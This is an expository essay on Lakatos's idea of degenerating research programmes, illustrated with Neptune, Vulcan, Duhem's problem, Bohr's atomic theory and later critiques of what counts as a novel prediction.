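# Predictive failure and scientific consensus: when a research programme is degenerating

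## What happens when a theory's prediction fails?

A research programme is degenerating when its successive theories no longer lead to correct predictions of new facts and only explain facts already known. The term comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science. He used "research programme" to mean a series of theories that share the same central claims and problem-solving methods, such as the successive accounts of the solar system that astronomers built on Newton's laws. His idea is part of a long debate about what scientists should do when observation contradicts a theory that nearly all of them accept. They can keep the theory and look for the mistake elsewhere, or they can begin to doubt the theory itself. Nineteenth-century astronomers twice kept Newton's theory of gravitation when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, which proved right in one case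 and wrong in the other.

### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and within a few decades the planet was straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published new tables of its motion. Even after allowing for the pull of the other known planets, he could not fit all the observations, some of which dated from before 1781, when observers had taken Uranus for a star. The old observations may have been bad, or, in Bouvard's words, "some foreign and unperceived cause" may have been acting on the planet (quoted in *Mathematical discovery of planets*, MacTutor history of mathematics archive).

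The new tables for Uranus soon went wrong as well, so errors in the old observations could not be the whole explanation. Astronomers considered a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet down, and a large unseen moon. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, favoured the more drastic idea that gravity might stop obeying Newton's inverse-square law over very large distances. Under that law, the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them. John Couch Adams in Cambridge and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris, working independently, suspected an undiscovered planet further out. Astronomers had often calculated how one known body disturbs another, but Adams and Le Verrier worked backwards from the disturbance to the position of the unknown planet.

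Le Verrier showed in November 1845 that Jupiter and Saturn could not account for the errors in Uranus's predicted orbit. The following June he argued against the other explanations, and on 31 August 1846 he published an orbit and a mass for a new planet to explain the errors. On 23 September, Johann Galle, an astronomer at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier asking him to look for the planet. That night Galle and an assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and in less than half an hour found a star that the chart lacked. The object, now called Neptune, lay one degree from the calculated position, according to NASA, and by the next night it had moved.

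Mercury posed a similar puzzle. Its elliptical orbit slowly turns, so its perihelion (the point nearest the Sun) moves forward. Most of this advance is due to the pull of the other planets. Le Verrier's 1859 calculation, which Ni (2005) sets out in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, put their effect at 526.7 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), more than half of it from Venus. The observed advance was 38 arcseconds greater. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised the excess to 42.95 in 1882, and the modern value is 42.98. The discrepancy is tiny, since at that rate the perihelion would need some three million years to gain one full turn. But Le Verrier had good reason to believe in it, because his calculation rested on 397 observations of Mercury from Paris and on 14 transits (passages across the face of the Sun), which fixed the planet's position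 to about one arcsecond.

Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a black dot cross the Sun that March, and in January 1860 Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) explains that the closer Vulcan lay to the Sun, the heavier it had to be to account for the excess. Le Verrier calculated an orbit of just under twenty days and predicted the dates of future transits. When nobody saw anything convincing on those dates, he adjusted the orbit. Two experienced observers reported new bodies near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave did not match. Eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 went partly to look for Vulcan, and according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) no credible evidence for it was ever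 found.

In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravitation, accounted for the excess advance of Mercury's perihelion without an undiscovered planet. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, gives the theory's prediction as 42.89 arcseconds a century. Newcomb's 1898 estimate of the excess was 41.24, give or take 2.09.

### Where the error lies

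Nobody can read the position of a planet off Newton's laws alone. The theory consists of three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To work out where Uranus should be on a given night, an astronomer must also assume how many other planets there are, how heavy they are, and that no force other than gravity has any noticeable effect on them. The astronomer must trust the telescope too. Philosophers call such added assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the "core" is the theory under examination and O is the observation that the astronomer expects, the reasoning behind a failed prediction runs:

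1. If the core and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, then O.
2. Not O.
3. Therefore the core is false, or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false.

The argument is valid, but the "or" in its last line creates a difficulty. In the early 1900s, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem wrote in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist whose prediction fails learns that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from the symptoms of the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Philosophers call this difficulty Duhem's problem and now also holist underdetermination, the name used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

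The false assumption about Uranus was an auxiliary one, that astronomers already knew of every planet large enough to matter, whereas the one about Mercury was in the theory's core. Gillies points out that the two anomalies looked very much alike, and nothing in the three lines distinguishes them. Airy's suspicion of the inverse-square law was therefore reasonable, though wrong about Uranus. Someone who suspected the law because of Mercury would have been correct to doubt it, and some people did. Ni lists several attempts in the later nineteenth century to explain Mercury by modifying the law of gravitation. They failed, as did the search for Vulcan, so suspecting the right assumption was not enough without finding a better one to replace it.

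Further evidence can sometimes narrow the choice. Airy asked both Adams and Le Verrier whether their planet would explain the errors in Uranus's distance from the Sun as well as in its position along the orbit. According to MacTutor, he was trying to tell whether the cause was a new planet or a failure of the inverse-square law. Adams did not reply, but Le Verrier's answer persuaded Airy that the planet was real, before anyone had seen it.

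Duhem's problem does not affect every hypothesis equally. Gillies gives the example of Kepler's first law, which states that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If a long series of observed positions does not lie on such an ellipse, the law is false, and little else could be at fault except the observations. The problem is serious for theories like Newton's, which predict what we see in the night sky only when combined with many other assumptions.

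Duhem's solution was what he called good sense (*le bon sens*). His example was the nineteenth-century dispute over light. Newton's followers took light to be a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured both speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory for years by altering one auxiliary hypothesis after another, then gave it up. Duhem argued that logic did not oblige Biot to do so, but that a scientist who held out any longer would have lacked good sense. This describes how scientists settle such disputes, but it offers little help while they still disagree, because each side will think it has good sense. Duhem's own judgement was not always reliable either. Gillies recounts that in a wartime booklet of 1915 Duhem denounced Einstein's relativity as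 an aberration of the German mind.

### Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher, wanted a stricter rule. As a student in Vienna he followed the news of the 1919 eclipse, when British expeditions confirmed Einstein's claim that the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars. He was struck by how risky the prediction was. If the shift had been absent, as most people would have expected from earlier physics, the theory would have been refuted. In his lecture *Science* (1957), Popper argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction. He thought supporters could always save a refuted theory with an ad hoc assumption, one made only to escape the refutation, but that this lowered the theory's scientific standing. He therefore insisted that "criteria of refutation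 have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper*).

Popper liked to cite Neptune as a critical test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. Astronomers would not have given up Newton's theory. They would have blamed the Earth's atmosphere or supposed that a belt of asteroids hid the planet. Something similar did happen with Mercury, where astronomers searched for an unseen planet for about half a century, found nothing, and still kept Newton's theory. Nobody had said in advance how many failed searches would count against the law of gravitation, and it is hard to see what number anyone could have named, since a small planet in the glare of the Sun would be easy to miss.

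A defender of Popper might reply that astronomers should still have set themselves a limit, and that breaking a rule about good practice doesn't refute it. But Popper himself came to accept that changing auxiliary hypotheses is a normal and respectable part of science, and that only some of these changes are ad hoc. The encyclopedia article on Popper treats this as arguably a substantial retraction. The hard part is still to say which changes are ad hoc.

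Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist turned historian, based his account on how scientists actually work. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) described fields organised around a paradigm, an achievement that everyone in the field recognises and that supplies model problems and solutions. Under a paradigm, scientists do "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they are not trying to test. When they cannot solve a puzzle, they first suspect the researcher, then the instruments. A stubborn failure is an anomaly, and most anomalies do not threaten the paradigm. But repeated failure to resolve one can bring on a crisis, in which scientists lose confidence in the framework and start to consider rivals. A revolution may follow, replacing the old paradigm with a new one. The anomaly in Mercury's perihelion lasted 56 years, from 1859 to 1915, without leading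 astronomers as a body to abandon Newton's theory.

Lakatos left Hungary after the Soviet invasion of 1956 and joined Popper's department at the London School of Economics in 1960. Like Kuhn, he held that scientists keep theories despite contrary evidence, and he thought they are often right to do so. Mercury was one of his main examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he believed that astronomers were right not to abandon Newton's theory even though it turned out to be wrong. He kept Popper's conviction that there must be an objective standard for telling good science from bad. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he complained that Kuhn had reduced scientific revolutions to something like religious conversion, a reading that Kuhn did not accept.

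Lakatos proposed that scientists stop judging theories one at a time, because every theory faces anomalies from the start. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, could not properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it. Lakatos thought scientists should instead look at the series of theories that a research programme produces as its supporters change the auxiliary hypotheses to protect its central claims, and ask whether the changes lead to new facts or only patch up old failures.

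### What experts agree on and what the evidence warrants

Throughout the search for Vulcan, nearly every astronomer accepted Newton's theory. This was a consensus, meaning agreement on a claim among nearly all the relevant experts, whatever produced it. Consensus in this sense is a social fact, which a historian could establish from journals and letters, or a pollster from a questionnaire, without examining the evidence for the theory. Judging whether the agreement is warranted does require examining that evidence. Lakatos wrote that a statement may be pseudoscientific even if everybody believes it, and scientifically valuable even if nobody does.

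Soviet biology is a clear case of scientists agreeing without good evidence. Trofim Lysenko, whom Stalin favoured, came to dominate the field and persecuted biologists who followed Gregor Mendel's account of heredity. Any agreement this produced reflected Lysenko's power, so it was not evidence about genes.

Astronomers in 1860, by contrast, had excellent grounds for accepting Newton's theory, which had predicted the return of Halley's comet and led to the discovery of Neptune. The theory was nevertheless false as an exact account of gravity, so a warranted consensus can also be mistaken. Duhem wrote that physicists had more than once overthrown principles accepted for centuries, and he considered even the law of gravitation provisional. Yet in the same passage, which Gillies translates because the English edition of Duhem's book omits it, he remarked that the most precise observations had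 not so far shown the law to be at fault. So although Duhem expected the law to change some day, he did not count Mercury's 43 arcseconds against it, which astronomers had by then known about for more than forty years.

Astronomers never reached a consensus that Vulcan existed. The French astronomer Emmanuel Liais said that he had been observing the Sun through a stronger telescope during Lescarbault's reported transit and had seen no planet. In 1860, Vulcan's credibility came from the standing of Newton's theory and from the discovery of Neptune, which Le Verrier had predicted from the same laws by the same method.

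A successful search does not by itself show that the prediction behind it was sound. The American astronomer Percival Lowell attributed remaining irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to a "Planet X" beyond Neptune, and in 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, working at the observatory Lowell had founded, discovered Pluto near the place Lowell had indicated. The discovery seemed to repeat that of Neptune. But MacTutor reports that Ernest Brown re-examined Lowell's data and showed that Lowell could not have made a correct prediction from them, which leaves luck as the explanation. We can now distinguish the case of Neptune from those of Vulcan and Pluto because we know how each turned out, but that does not explain how an astronomer at the time could have told a good rescue from a bad one.

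## What did Lakatos mean by a degenerating research programme?

Lakatos judged the rescue of a theory by whether it led scientists to something new. When Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by predicting unseen planets, astronomers found Neptune but never found Vulcan. Lakatos turned this contrast into a general theory in his long 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", reprinted posthumously in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). He gave a shorter and more combative version in his 1973 radio talk.

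### The hard core and the protective belt

Lakatos held that every research programme has a hard core, the central claims that its supporters agree not to give up when a prediction fails, even though they have not proved them. In Newton's programme these are the laws of motion and gravitation. A programme's auxiliary hypotheses, which in Newton's case include those about how the atmosphere bends the planets' light, form a protective belt around the core. When a prediction fails, supporters change something in the belt. Lakatos thought this reasonable only as long as the changes kept leading to new facts. If they stopped doing so, supporters might have to give up the core.

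A programme also has a heuristic, which is guidance on how to do research within it. The negative heuristic is to leave the core alone. The positive heuristic is a set of suggestions for developing the belt, and Lakatos illustrated it with the order in which Newton built his models of the solar system. Newton began with a single point planet moving round a fixed point Sun. This broke his own third law of motion, under which the planet pulls the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls the planet, so he let both circle their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, each attracted by the Sun but not by the others. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, which raised mathematical difficulties that, according to Lakatos, delayed the *Principia* by more than ten years. After that he made the balls spin and wobble. He started to look anxiously at the observations only when he let the planets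 attract one another. Many did not fit, and he went on to model planets that bulge.

Newton took the early steps without an anomaly prompting them. He knew that each model was false when he made it, and he knew roughly what would replace it. Lakatos therefore thought it pointless to refute any single model, and he held that scientists in a strong programme may set most anomalies aside for a time and follow their plan.

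The belt includes assumptions about the observations. In September 1694 Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and told him to reinterpret some of his data on the Moon because they contradicted Newton's theory. Flamsteed did so, and in October he wrote that Newton could take about 20 arcseconds off one figure. Lakatos defended this, though it looks like bending the facts to suit the theory, because Newton was correcting the theories that Flamsteed had used to turn what he saw into data. For example, Newton taught Flamsteed a better account of how the atmosphere refracts light.

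### Progressive and degenerating series

Since supporters can always change the belt, Lakatos needed a way to tell an improvement from a patch. He considered a series of theories T1, T2, T3 and so on. Scientists make each one from the one before by adding an auxiliary hypothesis, or by reinterpreting a term, in order to deal with an anomaly. Each theory must also keep whatever its predecessor got right. He then defined his terms as follows:

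1. The series is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact, one that scientists did not expect before.
2. It is also *empirically progressive* if observation confirms some of these new predictions.
3. It is *progressive* if it is both theoretically and empirically progressive.
4. Otherwise it is *degenerating*.

A series can therefore degenerate because its new theories predict nothing new or because their new predictions turn out false. The search for Vulcan is an example of the second. Let T1 be Newton's laws with the known planets, which gives the wrong advance for Mercury's perihelion. T2 adds a planet, Vulcan, which removes the anomaly and implies transits on certain dates. That is theoretical progress, but the transits fail to appear. T3 moves Vulcan to another orbit, which implies transits on other dates, and these also fail to appear. The series degenerates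 even though its supporters keep making risky predictions.

This verdict covers only one set of changes to Newton's theory. Astronomers might have been doing well with other problems at the same time, so the verdict on the whole programme depends partly on which changes one includes in the series. Taken literally, Lakatos's definition also requires every new theory to lead to a confirmed discovery. Later in the essay he asked only that each step predict something new, with a confirmation "every now and then". He set no time limit, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend made this an objection to the whole scheme.

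The definition also depends on what counts as novel. In 1970 Lakatos required a new fact to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of earlier knowledge. Someone who has concluded that all swans are white makes no progress by finding another white swan. But under this requirement Einstein seems to get no credit for explaining the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion, which astronomers had known about for decades. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, later persuaded him to loosen it.

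Nobody can tell from a theory alone whether it belongs to a progressive series. Lakatos pointed out that the same theories and the same evidence can form a progressive series or a degenerating one, depending on which came first. If physicists had collected all the evidence before anyone thought of the theories, the theories would fit it equally well but would not have led to any discovery.

### The rise and decline of Bohr's atom

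Lakatos's most detailed example of a programme that first progressed and then degenerated is Niels Bohr's atomic theory. In Ernest Rutherford's model of the early 1910s, electrons orbited a nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, such an atom should collapse, because an orbiting electron would radiate its energy away. Bohr ignored the contradiction for the time being and proposed in 1913 that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, and that an atom emits light only when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. The energy *E* released in the jump fixes the frequency *ν* of the light through *E* = *hν*, where *h* is Planck's constant.

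For hydrogen, these assumptions lead to a formula for the wavelengths *λ* of the emitted light:

1/*λ* = *R* (1/*a*² − 1/*b*²)

Here *R* is a constant that can be calculated from Bohr's theory, and *a* and *b* are whole numbers, with *b* larger than *a*. Each value of *a* gives a separate series of lines in the spectrum. Physicists already knew the series for *a* = 2, which Johann Balmer had described in 1885, and for *a* = 3, which Friedrich Paschen had found in 1908. Bohr's formula implied that there were others, and Lakatos credits Theodore Lyman with finding the series for *a* = 1 in 1914, Frederick Brackett with the one for *a* = 4 in 1922, and August Pfund with the one for *a* = 5 in 1924.

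Bohr's theory also faced an apparent refutation. In 1896 the astronomer Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in the light of a star, and Alfred Fowler later produced the same series in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Both attributed the lines to hydrogen, but Bohr's formula for hydrogen did not predict them. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which makes the constant in the formula four times as large. He predicted that the lines would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen, and they did.

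Fowler then objected that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. Correcting for this, as Newton had for the Sun and a planet, replaces the electron's mass *m*ₑ with *m*ₑ/(1 + *m*ₑ/*m*ₙ), where *m*ₙ is the mass of the nucleus. The heavier helium nucleus moves less, so the factor is about 4.0016 instead of 4. Fowler accepted this. Each objection had led to a more accurate theory and a new success.

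In 1915 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld extended the theory to elliptical orbits. He also allowed for the relativistic change in an electron's mass at high speed, which accounted for the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines that Albert Michelson had observed in 1891. Some lines that Sommerfeld's models predicted never appeared. Wolfgang Pauli explained why with his exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons in an atom from being in the same state. The principle also changed physicists' understanding of the periodic table and led to predictions of facts not yet known.

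Other failures led only to patches. Bohr's theory made the rotational energy of a two-atom molecule proportional to *m*², where *m* is a whole number. The spectrum depends on the differences between neighbouring energies, which in suitable units are 1, 3, 5 and so on, but measurements did not agree. Bohr's followers replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which makes the differences 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the formula then fitted. Their only reason for the change was that it worked, and Lakatos called it "sadly ad hoc".

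The spectra of alkali metals such as sodium contained unexplained pairs of lines. In 1924 Alfred Landé accounted for them with a special splitting rule, which Lakatos also considered ad hoc. In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck suggested instead that the electron spins. They admitted in a footnote that its surface would then have to move faster than light. Lakatos thought that by this time experimenters were finding anomalies faster than theorists could deal with them, and that the programme was degenerating.

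Wave mechanics replaced it, beginning in 1924 with Louis de Broglie's proposal that electrons also behave as waves. De Broglie could explain why only certain orbits were possible, which Bohr had simply assumed. His theory also led to a new fact, which Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer confirmed by showing that a crystal scatters electrons as it would scatter waves. Later versions solved problems that Bohr's theory could not and explained some of its patches. The term *m*(*m* + 1), for example, follows from the equations of wave mechanics.

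Lakatos deliberately tidied up this history, and he warned readers to take some of his statements with "tons" of salt. He listed spin among the steps that Bohr had planned from the start, but admitted in a footnote that Bohr accepted the idea only in 1926. He also thought it was a coincidence that de Broglie's paper appeared while Bohr's programme was in decline, and wondered what would have happened if it had appeared in 1914. The example is therefore weak evidence that degeneration leads to replacement. It does illustrate that an ad hoc change can be correct, since physicists still use both *m*(*m* + 1) and electron spin, though they no longer picture the electron as a spinning ball.

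### Ad hoc changes

Popper had condemned ad hoc assumptions without settling which assumptions deserve the name. Lakatos used his definition of progress to do so, and he distinguished three faults, which he numbered:

- **Ad hoc₁** changes lead to no new predictions. Landé's rule and the switch to *m*(*m* + 1) seem to belong here. Lakatos's own example was Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that earlier theories had not already ruled out.
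- **Ad hoc₂** changes lead to new predictions, but none that observation confirms. Lakatos's example was a 1924 theory of radiation by Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, all of whose new predictions failed.
- **Ad hoc₃** changes may even lead to confirmed predictions, but they do not follow from the programme's positive heuristic. A programme that relies on them turns into a collection of unrelated fixes.

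Lakatos needed something like the ad hoc₃ category because of a difficulty he called the tacking paradox. If an astronomer adds to Newton's laws a correct guess about the boiling point of a new liquid, and a chemist confirms it, the enlarged theory has predicted a new fact. The change is then progressive by the definition, although it does nothing for astronomy. Lakatos replied that an addition must be connected to the original theory by more than the word "and". He conceded that this was a kind of simplicity requirement, of the sort Duhem had relied on. So even Lakatos's rule requires judgement about which additions belong to a programme, and scientists may disagree about that.

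Lakatos allowed ad hoc changes. A scientist may use one to set a contradiction aside for a while and carry on working, as long as everyone treats the contradiction as a problem still to solve.

### Marxism and Carnap's inductive logic

In the radio talk, Lakatos used Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme outside natural science. He listed four of its predictions:

- the working class would sink into absolute poverty
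- the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society
- socialist societies would have no revolutions
- the interests of socialist countries would never conflict

Lakatos said that four of Marxism's predictions were bold but failed. Marxists predicted that the working class would become poorer, but living standards rose. They expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society, but it broke out in industrially backward Russia. They predicted that socialist societies would be free of revolutions, but there was unrest in East Berlin in 1953, in Budapest in 1956 and in Prague in 1968. They also predicted that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest, but the Soviet Union and China fell out. Marxists explained each failure, accounting for rising living standards, for instance, with a theory of imperialism. But Lakatos complained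 that they had "cooked up" these explanations after the event, and that none had led to the successful prediction of a surprising fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marxism as declining in two stages. At first Marxists made novel predictions that failed, so the programme was theoretically but not empirically progressive. Later they stopped making novel predictions and only explained what had already happened.

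Lakatos's case is plausible but brief. He did not say in the talk who had made each prediction or how it followed from the hard core of Marxism. A Marxist could therefore raise Duhem's problem again and reply that some of the predictions depended on dispensable assumptions. Lakatos would answer that Marxists may blame whichever assumption they like, as long as its replacement leads them to a new and correct prediction. But he was hardly a neutral judge. He had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, and the encyclopedia notes that he wanted a criterion that would place Soviet Marxism outside science. Marxism's failure to pass his test is therefore poor evidence that the test is a good one.

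Lakatos first used the idea of degeneration against a theory that was not empirical. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to construct an inductive logic, a set of rules for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Popper attacked the project, and most philosophers thought that Carnap won the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accepted in a 1968 paper that Carnap's replies to Popper were sound, but argued that the project had degenerated. Carnap had set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, but each solution raised smaller problems, until he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

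Lakatos accepted that a programme's problem could change, since philosophers may end up solving a more interesting problem than the one they began with. He objected to a programme whose members solve only problems that they themselves created along the way. Carnap made no predictions about the world, so Lakatos could not blame him for failed ones. He instead considered how far the work had moved from its original purpose. This is harder to judge than a failed prediction, because someone has to decide which problems are interesting. A defender of Carnap could say that simple cases with urns are the right place to start.

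### What the label does not mean

When Lakatos called a programme degenerating, he was judging how its series of theories had developed, not claiming that its hard core was false. He wrote that how much a theory predicts has "nothing to do with truth or falsity". Bohr's programme, for example, made its fastest progress while its assumptions contradicted one another.

Calling a programme degenerating does not mean that anyone has refuted it, since even the best programmes have anomalies. For example, the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements that contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity in the same year the theory appeared. Lakatos held that scientists have falsified a theory only when they have a better one, which must explain everything the old one explained, make new predictions, and have some of them confirmed.

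Whether a degenerating programme is pseudoscientific depends on how it degenerates. In the 1970 essay, Lakatos called a series of theories pseudoscientific if it was not even theoretically progressive. By that rule the search for Vulcan was degenerating but still scientific, because its supporters kept making new predictions. The rule is harsh on physicists who patched a formula to fit their measurements, as Bohr's followers did. In the radio talk he used "pseudoscientific" and "degenerating" almost as synonyms. He seems to have been most careful in his lectures at the London School of Economics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he described a continuous scale with pseudoscience at zero and theories of greater or lesser scientific merit above it. A programme can move down this scale and back up.

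Lakatos wrote that degeneration alone, like an old-fashioned refutation, is not a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme. There must also be a rival that explains the programme's successes and goes on to predict more. Until then, he thought its supporters could honestly try to revive it as long as they kept its record of failures public. One idea that did revive came from the British physician William Prout, who suggested in 1815 that all atoms are made of hydrogen. Physicists found a use for it decades after some chemists had given it up.

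### Inflation and stagnation

Recent philosophers have found Lakatos's two categories too crude. Anta (2025), in *Intellectual inflation*, criticises Lakatos for judging only theories, when scientists also produce models, concepts and data. Anta also thinks prediction too narrow a goal, since a field can advance by explaining or unifying what scientists already know, and doubts that anyone can separate a hard core neatly from its belt. Anta keeps the idea that there is more than one kind of progress, and uses it to define a particular way of degenerating. A field suffers from "intellectual inflation" over some period if:

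1. its output of papers and books grows considerably
2. its theories, models and concepts do not become more accurate, informative or coherent
3. it does not accumulate successful predictions, solved problems or good explanations

Anta applies this definition to two fields. One is the use of information theory, the mathematics of encoding and sending signals, to describe biological evolution. It began in 1961, when the geneticist Motoo Kimura described natural selection as a process that accumulates genetic information. A database search found 848 publications with ten or more citations, and the number published each year rose until 2016 and then fell. Anta compares descriptions of evolution from different decades and finds that the later ones are no more precise than Kimura's, and that no successful predictions depended on the idea of information. Anta concludes that the field was inflationary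 from 1961 to 2016. The field did give biologists useful statistical tools, such as methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees.

The other field is a branch of physics that studies systems not in equilibrium, such as a gas that is still settling down. Its physicists work with "ensembles", imaginary collections of many copies of a system in different states. The search found 755 publications in this field from 1938 to 2023, and their number also grew strongly. But this field grew without inflation, because physicists made the idea of an ensemble more mathematically exact and, in the late 1990s, derived theorems about very small systems that experiments later confirmed.

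The contrast between the two fields is useful, but the evidence about the first is not strong. The search looked for words such as "biology", "evolution", "information" and "theory" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and could easily have picked up papers on other subjects. Recent papers have also had less time to collect the required ten citations, which could produce a fall after 2016 even if interest had not declined. The finding that the concepts did not improve rests largely on a handful of quotations. One alleged failure is a calculation by the biologist Christoph Adami, which implied that the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* has about 700 binding sites for one protein. Experiments had found far fewer, but Adami left open whether some of the extra sites are real.

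Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, addresses a different problem. Physicists may have a theory that predicts new facts but no means of testing it. Under Lakatos's definition their programme is not progressive, since nobody has confirmed the predictions, but it seems unfair to put it in the same class as one whose predictions have failed. Branahl therefore proposes a third, neutral category. A programme is "stagnant" if it meets four conditions:

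1. It has gone without empirical success for so long that its own researchers regard this as a problem. How long depends on the field.
2. No rival programme is doing better.
3. The obstacle lies in outside limits, such as the power of instruments, the money available or human intelligence, and not in false predictions or a badly posed question.
4. The problem is important enough for many scientists to go on working on it.

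Lakatos once used "stagnating" too, but as a synonym for degenerating. Branahl's main examples come from fundamental physics. Some theories that go beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, imply new particles at energies of around 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts. Present colliders reach about 10⁴, and a planned successor might reach 10⁵ in some forty years. Even on a very generous estimate, new technology would reach only 10⁷, a hundred million times too low. A quantum theory of gravity would be even harder to test, and Branahl reports that physicists have no widely accepted idea for an experiment. In other parts of the same research, however, experiments have already excluded many versions of supersymmetry, which pairs each known particle with an undiscovered partner, and Branahl counts these branches as degenerating.

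The category fills a gap, because an untested prediction is not a failed one. The third condition is hard to apply, though, because supporters of a mistaken theory could also blame their instruments. To say that only outside limits are holding a programme back, one must believe that its approach is sound, which its researchers have not been able to test.

Branahl and Anta conflict over the fourth condition. Branahl takes generous funding and thousands of active researchers as signs that a problem is worth pursuing through a long period without results. Anta argues that funding and pressure to publish can keep a field growing after it has stopped producing knowledge. Branahl could therefore see a large, well-funded field with no confirmed predictions as stagnant while Anta saw it as inflated, and the field's size would not settle which of them was right.

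## Which predictions count as novel, and why should novelty matter?

For Lakatos, a programme is progressive only if it leads to novel facts, so whether a programme is degenerating depends on what "novel" means. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and a discovery that is novel under one is sometimes not novel under another. They contrast prediction with accommodation, which means building a theory to fit facts the theorist already knows.

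### Three definitions of novelty

Under the oldest definition, a fact is novel for a theory if nobody knew the fact when the author proposed the theory. Popper and the early Lakatos relied on something close to this, and added that the fact should be otherwise unexpected. A historian can apply the definition by looking up dates. But suppose two astronomers independently propose the same theory, one the day before an observation and the other the day after. The observation would be a novel success for only one of them, although the theory and the evidence are identical.

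Alan Musgrave, who edited two volumes of conference papers with Lakatos, proposed in 1974 that a consequence of a theory is novel if it does not also follow from the best rival theory available. Einstein gets credit for Mercury's orbit by this definition, because the extra advance of its perihelion does not follow from Newton's laws and the known planets. The definition suits scientists who want evidence to help them choose between theories, but it also gives credit for changes made to fit a known fact. Newton's laws together with the hypothetical planet Vulcan imply Mercury's advance, and in 1860 no rival theory did, so Le Verrier would get credit for the fact he had invented Vulcan to explain.

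According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that the theory's author had set out to solve. In practice, philosophers have taken this to mean that the author did not use the fact to build the theory, and they call it use-novelty. Le Verrier used Mercury's advance to work out Vulcan's mass and orbit, so by this definition he gets no credit for it.

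Use-novelty seems to make the strength of evidence depend on a theorist's state of mind. Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether a theory deserves belief. John Worrall, another early supporter of use-novelty, answered that the test is whether the theorist needed the fact to construct the theory, whatever he or she had in mind. One of his examples is the wave theory of light, whose core claim, that light is a wave, leaves open the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate the wavelength by shining this light through two slits and measuring the spacing of the bright and dark bands behind them. The theory with this wavelength added fits the bands, but if they had been further apart, the physicist would have calculated a longer wavelength. The bands therefore support the enlarged theory only if there are other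 reasons to believe that light is a wave. If the physicist then uses the same wavelength to predict the pattern behind a single slit, nothing is left to adjust, and success supports the wave theory itself.

### Was Zahar's definition ad hoc?

Lakatos accepted Zahar's change in their joint paper on Copernicus, published in 1976 after Lakatos's death. A fact now counted as novel if no rival programme predicted it and either nobody already knew it or the programme's supporters had not devised the hard core to explain it. Lakatos and Zahar argued that Einstein had been working on other problems, and that the result for Mercury came as an "unexpected present from Schwarzschild". The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution of Einstein's equations for the space around a star.

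Einstein published an approximate calculation of Mercury's orbit in November 1915, before Schwarzschild found his solution. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) cites historians who have suggested that Einstein took Mercury into account while he was developing the theory. If he did, Mercury's advance fails Zahar's test. It still passes Worrall's, because Einstein's 1915 equations contain no number that he could have adjusted to fit Mercury's orbit. Agreement with Newton's law where gravity is weak fixes their one constant, and the size of the advance then follows.

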